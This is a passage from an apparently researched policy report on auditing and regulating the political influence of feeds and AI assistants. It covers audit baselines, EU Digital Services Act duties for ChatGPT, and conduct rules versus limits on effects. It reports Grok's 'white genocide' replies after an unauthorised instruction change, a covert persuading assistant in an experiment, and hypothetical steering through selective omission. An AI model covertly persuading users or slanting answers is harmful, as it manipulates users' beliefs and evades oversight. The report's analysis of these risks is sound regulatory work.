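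Cen and Shah prove that a platform can sometimes show only feeds that pass the audit without losing any reward, such as revenue. In their example, revenue depends on a feed's average but not on its variety. The platform can therefore keep two users' averages apart and make both feeds more varied, so that they are harder to distinguish. In the calculation above, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the permitted gap between averages from 0.51 to 1.01. Cen and Shah welcome the added variety as a remedy for echo chambers, but it also lets the platform get around a limit on average opinion.

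If someone follows accounts that promote conspiracy theories, their baseline feed will contain those theories too, so a filtered feed full of them can pass the audit, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. In the X experiment, the algorithm had changed whom people followed, so a chronological feed can still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence. The audit's baseline is therefore closer to "switched off today" than to "never launched".

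### A baseline for written answers

An assistant composes its answers, so there is no unfiltered list of posts to compare them with. Auditors could use several substitutes.

| Compare the answer with | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the company's political instructions | A slant that the instructions add | A slant from training |
| The web pages the assistant retrieved | Selective or inaccurate summaries | A slant in which pages it retrieved, and any answer written without a search |
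| Rival assistants' answers | A slant peculiar to one company | A slant they all share |
| Its own answers to users with different politics | Answers tailored to the user's views | A slant that is the same for everyone |

The retrieved pages are the closest equivalent to an unfiltered feed. But the model without instructions is the best baseline for a rule about deliberate steering, because an auditor can ask the model the same questions with and without the instructions. Comparing answers to different users is the easiest to set up, and it fits Cen and Shah's original test without requiring a neutral version.

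The statistics may work better for an assistant than for a feed. An auditor can ask the same question about the carbon tax 1,000 times in separate conversations and treat each answer as one draw, which makes it more realistic to assume the draws are independent. Someone still has to score each answer's slant, and longer conversations will depend on what the user says.

An audit of an assistant's answers cannot show that the assistant moved opinion by less than 2 points, because text is an unreliable guide to its effects. In the Change.org study, more persuasively written petitions attracted no more support. Such an audit is better suited to enforcing a rule about the answers themselves.

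### The EU's rules for ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web when responding to users. The tier covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) takes its user count from the Commission's website, where the Commission notes that companies supply their own figures.

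Reports disagree about when OpenAI has to comply with the Digital Services Act. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, PPC Land the end of December, and the European Commission "by January 2027". Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union (2022), the duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, which rules out November. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the date is 31 December 2026. A slightly later notification would move it into January.

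By that date OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The assessment has to cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". OpenAI must consider how likely and severe the risks are, and how its algorithms, advertising and use of data affect them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, and independent auditors check its compliance every year.

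These articles specify no baseline, tolerance or method of estimation. A company has to compare the world with some alternative to find an *actual* effect, but it can identify a *foreseeable* one by reasoning about how its product might go wrong. It could therefore meet the duty without estimating how far ChatGPT has moved public opinion. Someone must also judge which changes in opinion are "negative". *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* describes such risk assessments as "unknown territory" for companies, academics and regulators.

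The closest thing to a demand for causal evidence is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which cover elections. They recommend testing whether safeguards work, for example with A/B tests, which can measure a safeguard's effect by randomly giving users a version of the product with or without it. For the review after an election, the guidelines list metrics such as response times to reported content, the reach of content the company acted on, and the number of policy violations, none of which shows whether anyone changed their mind.

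The campaign groups Liberties and EPD found that platforms' first risk assessments lacked data on whether their safeguards worked. The Commission can punish a poor assessment. According to PPC Land, it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, two years after designating it. Those risks are much easier to assess than effects on public opinion, because an inspector can buy a product and examine it.

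The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess. It describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it doesn't supply a common tolerance or baseline either.

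### Regulating conduct instead of effects

A rule could instead restrict what a company and its assistant do. It might forbid hidden instructions to argue for a policy, or require the same factual answer for users of every party. The European Commission already recommends similar measures for AI-generated content about elections. It says companies should base information on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, quote those sources accurately, and show users where the information came from.

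Rules about what a company does, rather than how it affects public opinion, avoid most of the difficulties with baselines. xAI took days to trace Grok's "white genocide" replies to an unauthorised change in its instructions. A rule against such instructions could have applied immediately, while the effect on public opinion is still unknown. Two companies whose assistants have overlapping effects could not use the overlap as an excuse. A company could also know before a release whether it complied, which it can't if compliance depends on how the public reacts.

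A limit on effects could also fail an assistant for correcting a false rumour, yet pass the covert assistant in the eight-week experiment. A ban on hidden persuasion would allow the correction and prohibit the covert persuasion.

The main objection is that large effects may come from conduct that nobody would think to prohibit. For example, an assistant could shift opinion through accurate answers that repeatedly leave out the same considerations. Several assistants that did this could each follow every rule and still have a large joint effect, which a rule-maker wouldn't notice without measuring effects.

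Some conduct rules also contain a counterfactual. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques when they lead people to take decisions they "would not have otherwise taken" and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Applying that ban means asking what a person would have decided without the manipulation, so the counterfactual concerns individual decisions rather than a country's average opinion.

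Conduct rules are a better basis for penalties because an auditor can check most of them directly. Trials of effects are still necessary to find out which conduct matters and to detect influence that the rules don't cover. The European Commission recommends releasing generative AI systems in stages to control unintended consequences, and a staged release could also serve as a trial. If companies chose at random which towns received a new version first, pollsters could compare opinions there with opinions in the towns still waiting.
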